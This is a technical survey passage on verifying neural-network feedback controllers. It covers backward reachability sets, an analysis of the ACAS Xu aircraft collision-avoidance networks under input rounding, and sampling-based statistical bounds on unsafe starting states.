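If disturbances push the plant, each start has many trajectories. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, published in March 2026, therefore distinguishes two backward sets. Let next(x, t) be the set of all states that the loop can reach from x in exactly t steps. For a target U,

mayₜ(U) = { x : next(x, t) overlaps U }

mustₜ(U) = { x : next(x, t) lies inside U }.

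A starting state in the *may set* reaches the target under at least one disturbance, and a starting state in the *must set* reaches it under every disturbance.

The running example with the earlier disturbance of ±0.1 shows the difference. For unsafe set B, the starts with 0.6 ≤ |x| < 0.8 are in the may set only. For example, the start 0.75 moves to the unsafe state −0.75 without a disturbance, but a disturbance of +0.1 moves it to the safe state −0.65 instead.

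"All unsafe starts" should mean the may set, since a start is dangerous if even one possible disturbance leads to a crash. The must set is useful for other purposes, such as finding the starts that are certain to reach a goal. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026), a short paper by the same four researchers, defined only the must set and used it both for reaching goals and for avoiding unsafe states. Under that definition, a system that always starts at 0.75 would count as avoiding B. The paper's optimisation problem already allowed any disturbance, so the error was in the definition, not the computed sets.

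Without disturbances, next(x, t) is a single state, so the may and must sets are equal.

### Joining the steps

Each backward set covers one exact number of steps. Suppose a vehicle moves one metre per step and the unsafe zone runs from 10 to 11 metres. Vehicles that are in the zone after exactly three steps started between 7 and 8 metres, but those that enter it within three steps started between 7 and 10. The analyst must therefore take the union of the sets for every step from 1 to the horizon.

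This union is exactly the unsafe start set for may sets, but for must sets it can leave out starts from which a crash is certain. For example, if some disturbances cause a crash at step 3 and all the others cause one at step 4, the start belongs to neither step's must set.

The analyst can stop after one step if the one-step set lies inside the target. Any state that reaches the target in two steps then also reaches it in one, so further steps add no new states. Rober and colleagues used this argument for a drone with six state variables. It also applies to unsafe set A in the running example, because the one-step set [−0.25, 0.25] lies inside A.

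### Enclosing the backward set

To compute an outer approximation for one step, an optimiser finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable under four conditions:

- the current state lies in the domain
- the control input is one that the network could produce there
- the next state follows from the plant, allowing any permitted disturbance
- the next state lies in the target.

For n state variables this takes 2n optimisations, and the results form a box. The box contains every state in the domain that may reach the target, provided that the encodings of the network and the plant include all real behaviour. FABRIC encodes both as mixed-integer linear programs. If the solver runs out of time, the method uses the best bound proved by then, so the box may be too large but never too small.

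A box cannot contain gaps, so for unsafe set B even a perfect optimiser returns the whole initial set unless the analyst first splits the domain at zero.

The choice of splits greatly affects the running time. In the drone example, the coarsest uniform grid that proved safety had 15,625 cells and took 1,365 seconds. Rober and colleagues then sampled states to find some that hit the obstacle and drew a box around them. Splitting inside that box is pointless because the final box has to include it, so they split the cells farthest from it. This took 28 seconds.

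### Shrinking the domain

States outside the first box cannot reach the target in one step, so the analyst can use the box as a new, smaller domain. The bounds on the network are usually tighter on this domain and may give a smaller box, which becomes the next domain. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) introduced this *domain refinement* for linear plants.

For unsafe set A, suppose the tool bounds ReLU from below with a line whose slope is 1 if the domain extends further above zero than below, and 0 otherwise.

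| Pass | Domain | Slope | Highest next state allowed | States kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | 0 | x | [−0.25, 1] |
| 2 | [−0.25, 1] | 1 | −x | [−0.25, 0.25] |

Two passes find exactly the unsafe starting states, although neither slope alone is enough on the original domain. For B, the relaxation flags every starting state in [−1, 1], so the domain doesn't shrink unless the analyst splits it first.

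DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes whose faces come from the faces of the target. Its bounds were up to 371 times tighter than those of earlier methods and took about 0.3 seconds to compute. But the number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because each backward set becomes the target for the next calculation.

FABRIC includes DRiPy, a version for nonlinear plants. It uses boxes again, but recomputes its enclosure of the plant on each smaller domain. In the experiments, it stopped after ten passes, or earlier if a pass shrank the volume by less than about 1%.

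Refinement keeps every unsafe starting state in the first domain but cannot recover any that the domain left out. In the appendix to the FABRIC paper, the unicycle's domain covers speeds from −1 to 1, but its initial speeds are 1.50 to 1.51. This may be a misprint. If the experiments used these values, the backward set could not contain any of the initial states, whatever the controller does. Before treating an empty overlap between the backward set and the initial set as proof of safety, an analyst should check that the domain contains the initial set and every state that trajectories pass through on the way to the target.

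### Treating several steps together

Backward reachability analysis can also be concrete or symbolic. The concrete version uses each box as the target for the next calculation, so it also keeps states that lead only to the box's spurious corners. The symbolic version puts the equations for several steps into one optimisation. Every state it keeps must have a complete path to the original target, though the path only has to satisfy the relaxed equations.

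Rober and colleagues compared the two methods on a double integrator. The step-by-step method, which Rober, Everett and How (2022) introduced in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, ended with a box 25.5 times the area of the tightest possible one. Keeping the constraints from all the steps reduced this to 5.7 times, with almost the same running time. The double integrator is linear, so each optimisation is an easy linear program. For nonlinear plants, every extra step adds integer variables, so an analyst may have to alternate between the two methods.

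### Finding starts that certainly reach the target

For an inner approximation, FABRIC uses the same test that identifies a wholly unsafe cell. It proposes a box inside the outer set and accepts it only if the box's forward bound lies wholly in the target. The guarantee comes entirely from this last check, so it does not matter how the method found the box. There are three ways to propose one:

- *SHARP* shrinks the outer box towards its centre.
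- *CRISP* simulates many points from the outer box and finds the largest box within the convex hull of those that reach the target.
- *CLEAN* looks for the largest box that contains none of the points that miss the target.

For unsafe set A, the outer set [−0.25, 0.25] itself passes the check. On this domain the triangle relaxation gives a lowest next state of exactly −0.25, which is still in A. The inner and outer approximations are therefore equal.

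For B, the outer set is [−1, 1], and SHARP fails because every box centred on zero contains safe starts. CRISP also fails, because the convex hull of the unsafe starts at both ends includes the safe starts in the middle. CLEAN can find a box close to either [−1, −0.7] or [0.7, 1], but the analyst has to remove that box and search again to find the other.

### Results for the outer and inner sets

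The FABRIC experiments compare DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, a backward reachability tool for nonlinear plants that developed from Rober and colleagues' work. Both tools computed sets five steps backward. The experiments use a unicycle model with four state variables and an attitude-control model with six. The researchers trained a small, a medium and a large controller for each.

| System and controller | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
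|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, small | 1,840 (5,501 s) | 151 (61 s) | 40 (1,898 s) |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Unicycle, large | 1,820 (4,740 s) | 151 (101 s) | 42 (1,611 s) |
| Attitude, small | 373,000 (1,872 s) | 25,700 (78 s) | 125 (1,166 s) |
| Attitude, medium | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |
| Attitude, large | 373,000 (2,257 s) | 25,700 (146 s) | 125 (627 s) |

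The table gives the volume of each outer set, with the running time in brackets. With refinement, DRiPy's sets are over 40 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's for the unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller for attitude control. HyBReach-MILP ruled out little more than a third of the attitude domain, which has a volume of about 593,000, while DRiPy ruled out all but 0.02%.

Part of this gap comes from the 900-second limit on each solver call. HyBReach-MILP often reached it and had to return looser bounds. For attitude control, it also used a coarser approximation of the plant because it timed out otherwise. On TORA, an easier benchmark with a moving cart, HyBReach-MILP was faster than DRiPy and gave tighter sets than DRiPy without refinement. With refinement, DRiPy's sets were about 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's.

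For inner sets, the comparison is with BURNS, a 2025 tool by Sidrane and Tumova, which the FABRIC team reimplemented. These are the results for the medium controllers, with volumes in ten-thousandths:

| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 6.35 (33 s) | 0.19 (7 s) | 3.82 (9 s) | 0.02 (7 s) |
| Unicycle | none (1,524 s) | 58.9 (126 s) | 343 (117 s) | 147 (36 s) |
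| Attitude | failed | 1.31 (18,528 s) | 6.68 (5,724 s) | 4.47 (14,280 s) |

BURNS found the largest set on TORA, but no usable set on the harder systems. It has to sample the whole domain, and in six dimensions even 50 million samples were too sparse. FABRIC's methods sample only from the outer set, which is much smaller. They also check each box with a forward analysis, while the guarantee for BURNS's sets in the experiments rested on how BURNS constructs them.

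### Why these volumes do not bracket one set

The sets in the two tables have different targets. The outer sets contain the states that may reach the *avoid set*, which is the unsafe set. The inner sets contain states that must reach the *goal set*, where the system is supposed to end up. The volumes for the medium unicycle controller, 0.0343 for the inner set and 42 for the outer set, are therefore not lower and upper bounds on the volume of the same backward set.

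In all three benchmarks the avoid and goal sets do not overlap, so a start that is certain to be in the goal set at step 5 cannot be in the avoid set at that step. The inner volumes therefore contain no starts that are unsafe at step 5, and cannot be used to measure how much the outer sets overestimate.

To bound the set of unsafe starts from both inside and outside, the analyst would have to run the inner method with the unsafe set as its target. Every start in an accepted box would then certainly enter the unsafe set at the given step. Without disturbances, the true set would contain these boxes and lie within the outer set, and the rest of the outer set would be undecided. With disturbances, the inner boxes approximate the must set, so even exact calculations would leave a gap between the inner and outer sets, containing the starts that fail under only some disturbances.

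The FABRIC experiments do not include such a run. It would probably be harder for attitude control, where the avoid set has a volume of 0.00043 and the goal set has a volume of 1, so a box would have to reach a set about 2,300 times smaller than the goal set.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes inner and outer approximations for the same target in a single run. Like PREMAP, it puts linear lower and upper bounds on each target condition. It splits undecided regions along whichever input or group of neurons should tighten the bounds most.

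BernBRS works only for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, which are smooth curves with easily computed bounds. An analyst with a ReLU controller would need to train a Bernstein network to replace it. Albool and Shoukry apply the method to a simulated running robot by putting a linearised model of the plant and its controller into one such network. The guarantee covers this model, and only experiments link the model to the original simulator.

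### Combining the two directions

The full FABRIC strategy runs forward from the initial set for F steps and backward from the unsafe set for B steps, where F + B is the horizon. The system is safe if no forward set up to step F overlaps the unsafe set and the forward set at step F does not overlap any backward set. Backward steps usually take more computation, so the experiments used forward analysis for at least three quarters of the horizon.

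| System | Forward steps + backward steps | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, avoiding the unsafe set | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 10–17 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

For the unicycle, replacing the last three forward steps made the safety check 4.5 to 7.2 times faster. For attitude control, the safety check was about 1.7 times faster, but the goal check was 1.2 to 1.5 times slower. On TORA, both checks were slower. A single forward run can check both requirements, while FABRIC needs two runs. Counting both runs, FABRIC was still 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for the unicycle, but took about twice as long for attitude control.

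These times are for checking the initial set as a whole. If the forward set at step 47 overlaps a backward set, the analyst still has to find the unsafe starts, either by continuing backward to step 0 or by repeating the forward part on small cells of the initial set.

### When to work backwards

Backward analysis works best when the unsafe set is small and the controller steers the system away from it. Few states then lead to the unsafe set, so the backward sets stay small even if forward trajectories spread out. Backward analysis is also useful when the initial set is large or not yet fixed, because the analyst can compute the backward sets first and choose the permitted starting states afterwards.

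A strongly stabilising controller has the opposite effect. Suppose x' = x/2. Forward sets and their errors halve at each step. Backward sets and their errors double, so a box that starts 0.1 too wide is about 102 too wide after ten steps. Forward splitting is the better choice for such a system, especially over a long horizon.

A forward grid may also need fewer dimensions than the system has state variables, as in Clavière and colleagues' aircraft encounters. A backward set generally extends in every state variable, because the unsafe set does not determine the system's starting speed or heading. The unicycle's initial set has a volume of only 0.00000025, while the refined backward sets have volumes of about 40, so most of a full backward computation would describe states from which the system never starts.

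## Rounding the state: the aircraft collision-avoidance case

Much of the work in a backward analysis is bounding the network's possible outputs over a whole region of states. Rounding the network's input leaves only finitely many possible values, so an analyst can run the network on each one instead.

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) puts a rounding step in front of two networks for aircraft collision avoidance, so each network receives only points on a fixed grid. The grid has 860,672 points, and running the larger network on all of them took 0.87 seconds. Checking one safety requirement, which involved 60 points, took 0.002 seconds, compared with 171 seconds for a verifier that analyses the network's layers. The check can also run the same code as the aircraft, which rules out errors from a verifier's approximate arithmetic.

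These requirements concern single decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, extend the idea to the closed loop and describe their method as sound and complete. The method found real collisions within a minute, but neither of its two theorems guarantees that it will find all the unsafe starting states.

### The system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells one aircraft, the *ownship*, how to turn to avoid another, the *intruder*. Its rules come from a table of about two gigabytes. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up about a thousandth of the space. This report discussed those networks earlier, but without a plant.

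Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which in this model means flying straight. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The network's inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and both speeds.

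A state is unsafe if the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. A starting state is one in which they are more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, the limit of the system's range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. In the two flight modes, either both aircraft stay at the same altitude or the time until they lose vertical separation decreases by one second every second.

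Bak and Tran assume, in the system's favour, that sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They also check for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft meet head-on, each flying at 1,000 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so a collision can fall between two checks. Bak and Tran point out that enlarging the sets would cover these gaps, but they did not do this.

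### What rounding does to the unsafe starts

Bak and Tran divide the states into cells by relative position, heading and speed. In the *rounded loop*, the network receives the current cell's representative point, while the aircraft still move from their exact state.

The running example shows how rounding changes the unsafe starts. We divide [−1, 1] into four cells of width 0.5 and give the controller the midpoint of the cell that contains the state. A start between 0 and 0.5 counts as 0.25, so the controller outputs −0.5. A start between 0.5 and 1 counts as 0.75, so it outputs −1.5. For negative starts, the output is still zero.

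| | Unsafe starts in the original loop | Unsafe starts in the rounded loop |
|---|---|---|
| A (−0.25 and above) | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−0.25, 0) and [0.25, 0.5) |
| B (−0.7 and below) | [−1, −0.7] and [0.7, 1] | [−1, −0.7] and [0.5, 0.8] |

The original and rounded loops have the same total length of unsafe starts, but the rounded loop misses half of the unsafe starts for A and a third of those for B, and marks an equal length of safe starts as unsafe. The overall safety result can also be wrong. If the initial set were [0.85, 1], the rounded loop would be safe for B, although every start in that set is unsafe in the original loop.

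These errors arise because the state is rounded only in the analysis. If the controller on the aircraft also rounds the state, as Jia and Rinard propose, the system with rounding is the real system and the errors disappear.

### The backward search

The search starts from the collisions. Only the relative positions and headings matter, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of collision. They divide the possible collision states into partitions by the ownship's position and heading, both speeds, the last advisory and the flight mode. Each partition is a star set with eight dimensions, namely the position and velocity of each aircraft along two axes. For each partition, the search proceeds as follows:

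1. It undoes one second of flight. Once the advisory is fixed, the motion in these eight dimensions is linear, so multiplying by a matrix gives the exact earlier set.
2. It lists the cells that this earlier set touches. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, it runs the corresponding network on the cells' representative points.
3. It keeps the cells whose output matches the advisory it has just undone.
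4. If one of these cells lies wholly beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a starting state and reports "unsafe".
5. Otherwise it repeats the process. If every cell matched, it continues with the whole earlier set. If only some did, it continues separately with the part of the set inside each matching cell.

The search reports "safe" for the partition when no earlier states remain. It inverts only the plant and runs the networks forwards, so the size and type of network hardly matter. It also has no fixed horizon, so in theory a path could run backwards forever without reaching a starting state, but Bak and Tran never encountered such a path.

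### The soundness theorem

The first theorem is that the rounded loop is safe if the search returns "safe" for every partition. To prove it, suppose the rounded loop had a path from a starting state to a collision. The path ends in one of the partitions, because together they cover all collision states. Undoing the last advisory gives a set that contains the state one second earlier. The rounded loop followed this path, so the network must give that advisory for the state's cell, and the search therefore keeps the cell. The same argument applies to every earlier second, until the search reaches the starting state and reports "unsafe".

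The method is therefore sound for the rounded loop, under the once-a-second definition of a collision. An "unsafe" report is less reliable. In the first experiment, four squares with 500-foot sides cover the collision circle and some positions outside it, so a path can end in a square without ending in a collision.

### The completeness theorem

The second theorem covers a procedure that repeats the search with smaller cells. Whenever the search finds a starting state, Bak and Tran simulate the original loop from that state, without rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, Bak and Tran halve one of the cell widths, taking the widths in turn, and search again. The theorem states that this procedure ends either with a proof that the rounded loop is safe or with a real collision in the original loop.

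The proof relies on the idea of a *robustly unsafe* system, which has a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in a collision. Because the advisories are the same, one matrix maps the whole ball to its final states. The matrix is invertible, so these final states fill an ellipsoid with positive volume. Once the partitions are small enough, one fits inside the ellipsoid. Tracing that partition back through the same advisories leads into the ball, where every starting state is unsafe.

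The claim in the published proof that every start found from such a partition lies in the ball is slightly too strong. Up to five previous advisories can be consistent with the same state, so a collision may have several possible histories, and the search stops at the first starting state it finds. That start could belong to another history that exists only in the rounded loop. A search that continued through all the histories would eventually find the ball.

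An unsafe start may have no such ball around it, for example if it lies exactly where the network switches between two advisories. Bak and Tran argue that the procedure still ends even if every unsafe start is like this, because computers store numbers with finite precision, so the cells cannot shrink forever. They acknowledge that this is less practical.

Neither outcome gives the full set of unsafe starts in the original loop. A real collision is only one counterexample. A proof that the rounded loop is safe ends the procedure, but the original loop may still have unsafe starts, as Bak and Tran state explicitly. "Complete" here is even weaker than complete for the verdict, because the procedure can end without settling whether the original loop has an unsafe start.

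Refining further does help. For any start with a ball of this kind around it, the rounded loop gives the same advisories as the original loop once the cells are small enough, and so flags the start at that width and below. But the necessary width differs from start to start and has no known minimum, so at any width an analyst cannot tell how many unsafe starts are still missing. Bak and Tran also suggest starting the refinement with the regions that a coarser search found unsafe. This is a sensible way to find one counterexample quickly, but the regions that the coarser search wrongly cleared come last.

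### The missing error bound

In the running example, rounding the state to cells of width q changes the next state by at most q. An analyst can allow for this by enlarging the unsafe set by q. With q = 0.1, the threshold for A drops from −0.25 to −0.35, and the rounded loop flags [−0.35, 0.3) and [0.35, 0.4). These intervals contain every unsafe start in the original loop and some safe ones.

ACAS Xu needs a different bound because a tiny change in the state can change the advisory. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues simulated the same encounters with two tools that compute the aircraft's motion slightly differently. In one scenario, the two simulations produced different advisories at one step, and their ownship positions differed by up to about 1,100 feet, more than twice the collision distance.

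The bound therefore has to cover the advisories. Each network scores every advisory and selects the one with the lowest score. If no score changes by more than e between a cell's representative point and any other point in the cell, an advisory can be selected somewhere in the cell only if its score at the representative point is within 2e of the lowest score there. If the search kept a cell whenever any such advisory matched, and continued after finding the first starting state, it would follow every path of the original loop, and the starting states it flagged would include all the unsafe ones. A path on which only one advisory is possible in each cell would also be certain to occur in the original loop, so these paths would give an inner approximation.

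Proving such a bound means analysing the inside of the network over every cell, which is the work that rounding avoids.

### The collisions it found

For the first attempt, Bak and Tran set the cell widths to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This gives 4 position squares, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 flight modes, for a total of 1,267,200 partitions. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a starting state in less than a minute, and simulations of the original loop from such states confirmed real collisions.

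In one of them, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might solve this. The second case is more worrying because the ownship has already cleared the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the system turns it back into that path. Safety studies often compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

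Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With cells of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they proved the rounded loop safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million partitions. The proof covers only the rounded loop, so the original loop could still have collisions at those speeds.

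The rounded loop was unsafe for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second. Refinement led to a real collision in which the ownship flew at 964.1 feet per second, in the mode where vertical separation runs out. That happens after 75 seconds, when the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart, only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit.

Restricting the intruder's speed instead did not make the system safe. In one collision, the intruder flies at only 390.1 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers. Bak and Tran think this is the likely cause of the jump.

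### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations in each flight mode, using the original loop and the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained an average of 17.07 unsafe runs, or about one in 88,000. In the other mode, the average was 0.07 unsafe runs, or about one in 21 million, because a random start leads to an unsafe run only if it also has the right time until vertical separation runs out.

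| | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder in a collision, same altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, same altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, vertical separation running out | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

An analyst with only the simulations might have concluded that a fast ownship or a slow intruder was enough to prevent collisions. However, the simulations estimate how common unsafe starts are, which the search does not do because it returns at most one path per partition.

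### Forward studies of the same system

Forward studies can analyse the original networks without rounding, but those on ACAS Xu and its close relatives cover far fewer starts. Clavière and colleagues divided the encounters described earlier into 198,764 cells, with the speeds fixed at 700 and 600 feet per second. Their analysis, which also covers the time between decisions, proved 90.3% of the starts safe after 12 days of computation and up to two rounds of splitting. Where the intruder came from the left or right, it proved only about 75% safe. The 9.7% of all starts not proved safe are an outer approximation of the unsafe starts within their model. Bak and Tran's search provides no such region.

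Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved safety in ten scenarios. In each one, the speeds are fixed and the ownship starts somewhere in an area of 10,000 by 400 feet. One of their tools took 172 seconds per scenario on average, and the other took about 39 hours. The researchers say the scenarios are not meant to cover the whole state space, and proving ten areas safe does not contradict the collisions that Bak and Tran found elsewhere.

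In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues covered all starting positions and headings for a related system, but at only one pair of speeds, 186 and 142 feet per second. They divided the states into a grid and used a verifier to find every advisory the network might give anywhere in each cell, which Bak and Tran's search lacks. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse to show whether the system was safe. With 34.6 million cells, the analysis proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when vertical separation runs out. When both aircraft's turn rates could be off by 0.2 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance fell to 475 feet, which is too little to prove safety but does not prove that a collision can happen.

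Bak and Tran cite an earlier study of a simpler system that took 227 processor hours to analyse 74 million cells at one pair of speeds. At the same speeds, their own method proved the rounded ACAS Xu loop safe in 60.6 seconds. The earlier study gave a stronger guarantee because it bounded the networks over whole cells, which took most of the 227 hours.

### Later work and controllers that round by design

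Most later work on the ACAS Xu networks still checks single decisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses ten requirements on the 45 networks, in 186 tasks that do not model aircraft motion. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) also checks single decisions, using versions of the networks with rounded weights.

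Rounding inside the network can invalidate a proof, because most verifiers assume exact real numbers while aircraft computers use finite precision. It does not make the set of possible states any smaller. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that, for the usual linear requirements, checking the finite-precision network is still in NP, like the idealised problem.

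*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks whether the neural network in a vertical collision-avoidance system follows a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state. The rule has already been proved safe for unlimited time, so the check can prove safety without closed-loop reachability analysis. But a state in which the network breaks the rule is not necessarily an unsafe starting state, because a later advisory may still prevent the collision.

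Some newer controllers are designed to round the state. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, combine networks with a table of corrections for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one horizontal and one vertical. They run each network on every point of its grid and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. The networks are right at 99.65% of the grid points on average for the horizontal system and 97.77% for the vertical one. In flight, the controller rounds the state to the nearest grid point.

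The resulting controller always agrees with the original table at the grid points. This does not prove that the aircraft avoid each other, because the table itself may allow collisions. Irfan and colleagues could guarantee a separation of only 781 feet for the table behind their own networks, less than the 1,000 feet they had proved for the networks.

Bak and Tran's soundness theorem would apply directly to this kind of controller if the search used exactly the same rounding as the controller. The horizontal system rounds distances and angles, so its cells have curved edges, but the search needs cells with flat faces. An analyst would have to adapt one to the other. Size is also an obstacle. Each horizontal network covers 53,792 grid points with both speeds fixed at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion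 points.

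## Sampling and statistical guarantees of coverage

A controller with a billion grid points is too large for most of the analyses so far, but an analyst can always simulate randomly chosen starting states. The results give a likely upper limit on how much of the initial set is unsafe, but they prove nothing about individual states that weren't simulated.

### The basic bound

Suppose a share p of a region is unsafe, and an analyst draws n starts from the region uniformly and independently. Each start is safe with probability 1 − p, so all n are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a larger unsafe share, that probability would be lower still. The analyst picks a small risk a and draws enough starts to make (1 − p)ⁿ at most a, which means

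n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p).

If all n starts are safe, the analyst can state with confidence 1 − a that the unsafe share is below p. For a share of 0.1% and a confidence of 95%, this takes 2,995 samples. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes relatively few more, 13,809 in total, but halving p doubles the number of samples.

The confidence describes the procedure, not the particular region. If the unsafe share were *p* or more, at most a fraction *a* of such experiments would find no failures.

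The same formula gives the number of runs needed to see a rare failure. In the simulated aircraft encounters where vertical separation runs out, Bak and Tran found 0.07 unsafe runs per 1.5 million. At that rate, it takes about 64 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. A batch of 1.5 million would show none about 93% of the time.

The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, which makes sampling attractive for large systems. However, the unsafe share depends on the distribution of the sampled starting states. It is a share of volume only if the analyst samples uniformly, and otherwise it is a probability under the chosen distribution. If the system in use starts in some regions up to ten times as often as the sampling assumed, the probability of an unsafe start may be up to ten times p.

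### What a small share can hide

In the running example, let the unsafe set contain every state at or above −0.0005. The unsafe starts are then [−0.0005, 0.0005], or 0.05% of the initial set. A run of 2,995 random starts misses this interval 22% of the time. In those cases, the analyst would correctly report an unsafe share below 0.1% but would not know that the interval exists.

A region that takes up a small share of the volume can still be wide. In six dimensions, a cube with 0.1% of the volume spans nearly a third of each variable's range.

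Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study what is needed to turn a bound on probability into a bound on distance. They assume that the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of e^(LT) over a horizon T, where L is a constant of the system. The same assumption also implies that if a trajectory ends at depth r inside the unsafe set, every start within e^(−LT)·r of its own start ends in the unsafe set too. These starts form a pocket of known minimum size, and enough random samples will probably hit every such pocket if the initial set has no thin spikes.

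The number of samples can be enormous. For d state variables, Liu and colleagues prove that with fewer than

e^(dLT) · (R/r)^d · ln(1/(2a)) / 2^(d+1)

samples, every method of estimating the reachable set has a more than a chance of being off by more than r on at least one system. Here R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. With six state variables, an accuracy of a tenth of R, a risk of 5% and LT = 1, the formula gives 7.3 million samples. Doubling the horizon raises this to 2.9 billion.

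This is a worst case, and it applies to independent samples. Liu and colleagues also tested simulated robot arms, using both uniform sampling and an adaptive method that selects informative starting states. By their fitted trends, halving the error with uniform sampling takes about 12 times as many samples for an arm with four state variables and 65 times as many for one with eight. Adaptive sampling reduces these factors to about 7 and 23, but the factor still grows with the dimension.

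### Counting and listing the violating inputs

Most statistical methods for finding whole regions of failures were developed for a single pass through a network. *#DNN-Verification* means counting or measuring the inputs in a region that lead to forbidden outputs, and *AllDNN-Verification* means finding all of them. The set of these inputs is the preimage that PREMAP approximates. AllDNN-Verification can also be stated for the safe inputs. Both tasks are #P-hard, as explained earlier, so large networks need approximations.

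*The #DNN-Verification Problem* includes CountingProVe, a randomised method for counting violating inputs. It samples violating inputs, splits the region at their median and keeps one half, chosen by a coin toss. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough for an exact counter, then doubles the count once for every split. Because each half is chosen by a coin toss, the result is right on average, even if the violations are unevenly divided between the halves. A single result can be too high, so the method divides it by 2^β, where the user chooses β. By Markov's inequality, the divided result exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). The method runs several times and takes the smallest result. With β = 1 and ten repetitions, the chance that this result is too high is below one in a thousand.

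The output is a lower bound on the share of violating inputs, without their location.

### Listing regions with sampled bounds

To locate them, Marzari and colleagues developed ε-ProVe. The method first adds a node to the network so that its single output is negative exactly when the requirement fails. It then labels boxes of inputs safe, unsafe or undecided and splits the undecided ones down to a minimum size, like the cell procedure described earlier. However, it judges each box by the network's outputs for n random inputs from that box. It labels a box safe if the smallest sampled output is zero or more, and unsafe if the largest is negative. The sampled range lies inside the true range, so a "safe" box may contain violations that the samples missed.

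A 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks on *tolerance limits* gives the number of samples needed. Tolerance limits are bounds, taken from a sample, that should hold for most future draws. The sampled minimum lies above every output in the lowest-output share p of the box only if all n samples miss that share, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So, with confidence 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, at most a share p of the box has outputs below the sampled minimum. This is the basic bound again, and it holds whatever the shape of the network's function.

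The method tests many boxes, and each test adds to the chance of an error. A share of 0.5% with 99.9% confidence requires 1,379 samples for one box. Keeping the same confidence over 10,000 boxes at once requires about 3,200 samples per box, a little more than twice as many. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

| Network | Safe boxes | Safe share found | Reference value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
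| Small test network (2 inputs) | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact count, 234 min) | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation (22 inputs) | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (a million samples) | 60.6 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (5 inputs) | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (a million samples) | 26.9 s |

Across all tests, the estimated safe share was 1.27% too low on average. Plain sampling estimates this share in about half a second, so the benefit of the longer computation is that it locates the boxes.

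### What the confidence statement covers

The theorem behind ε-ProVe provides guarantees for both safety and coverage. For safety, it guarantees that, with the chosen confidence, every box labelled safe is at most 0.5% unsafe.

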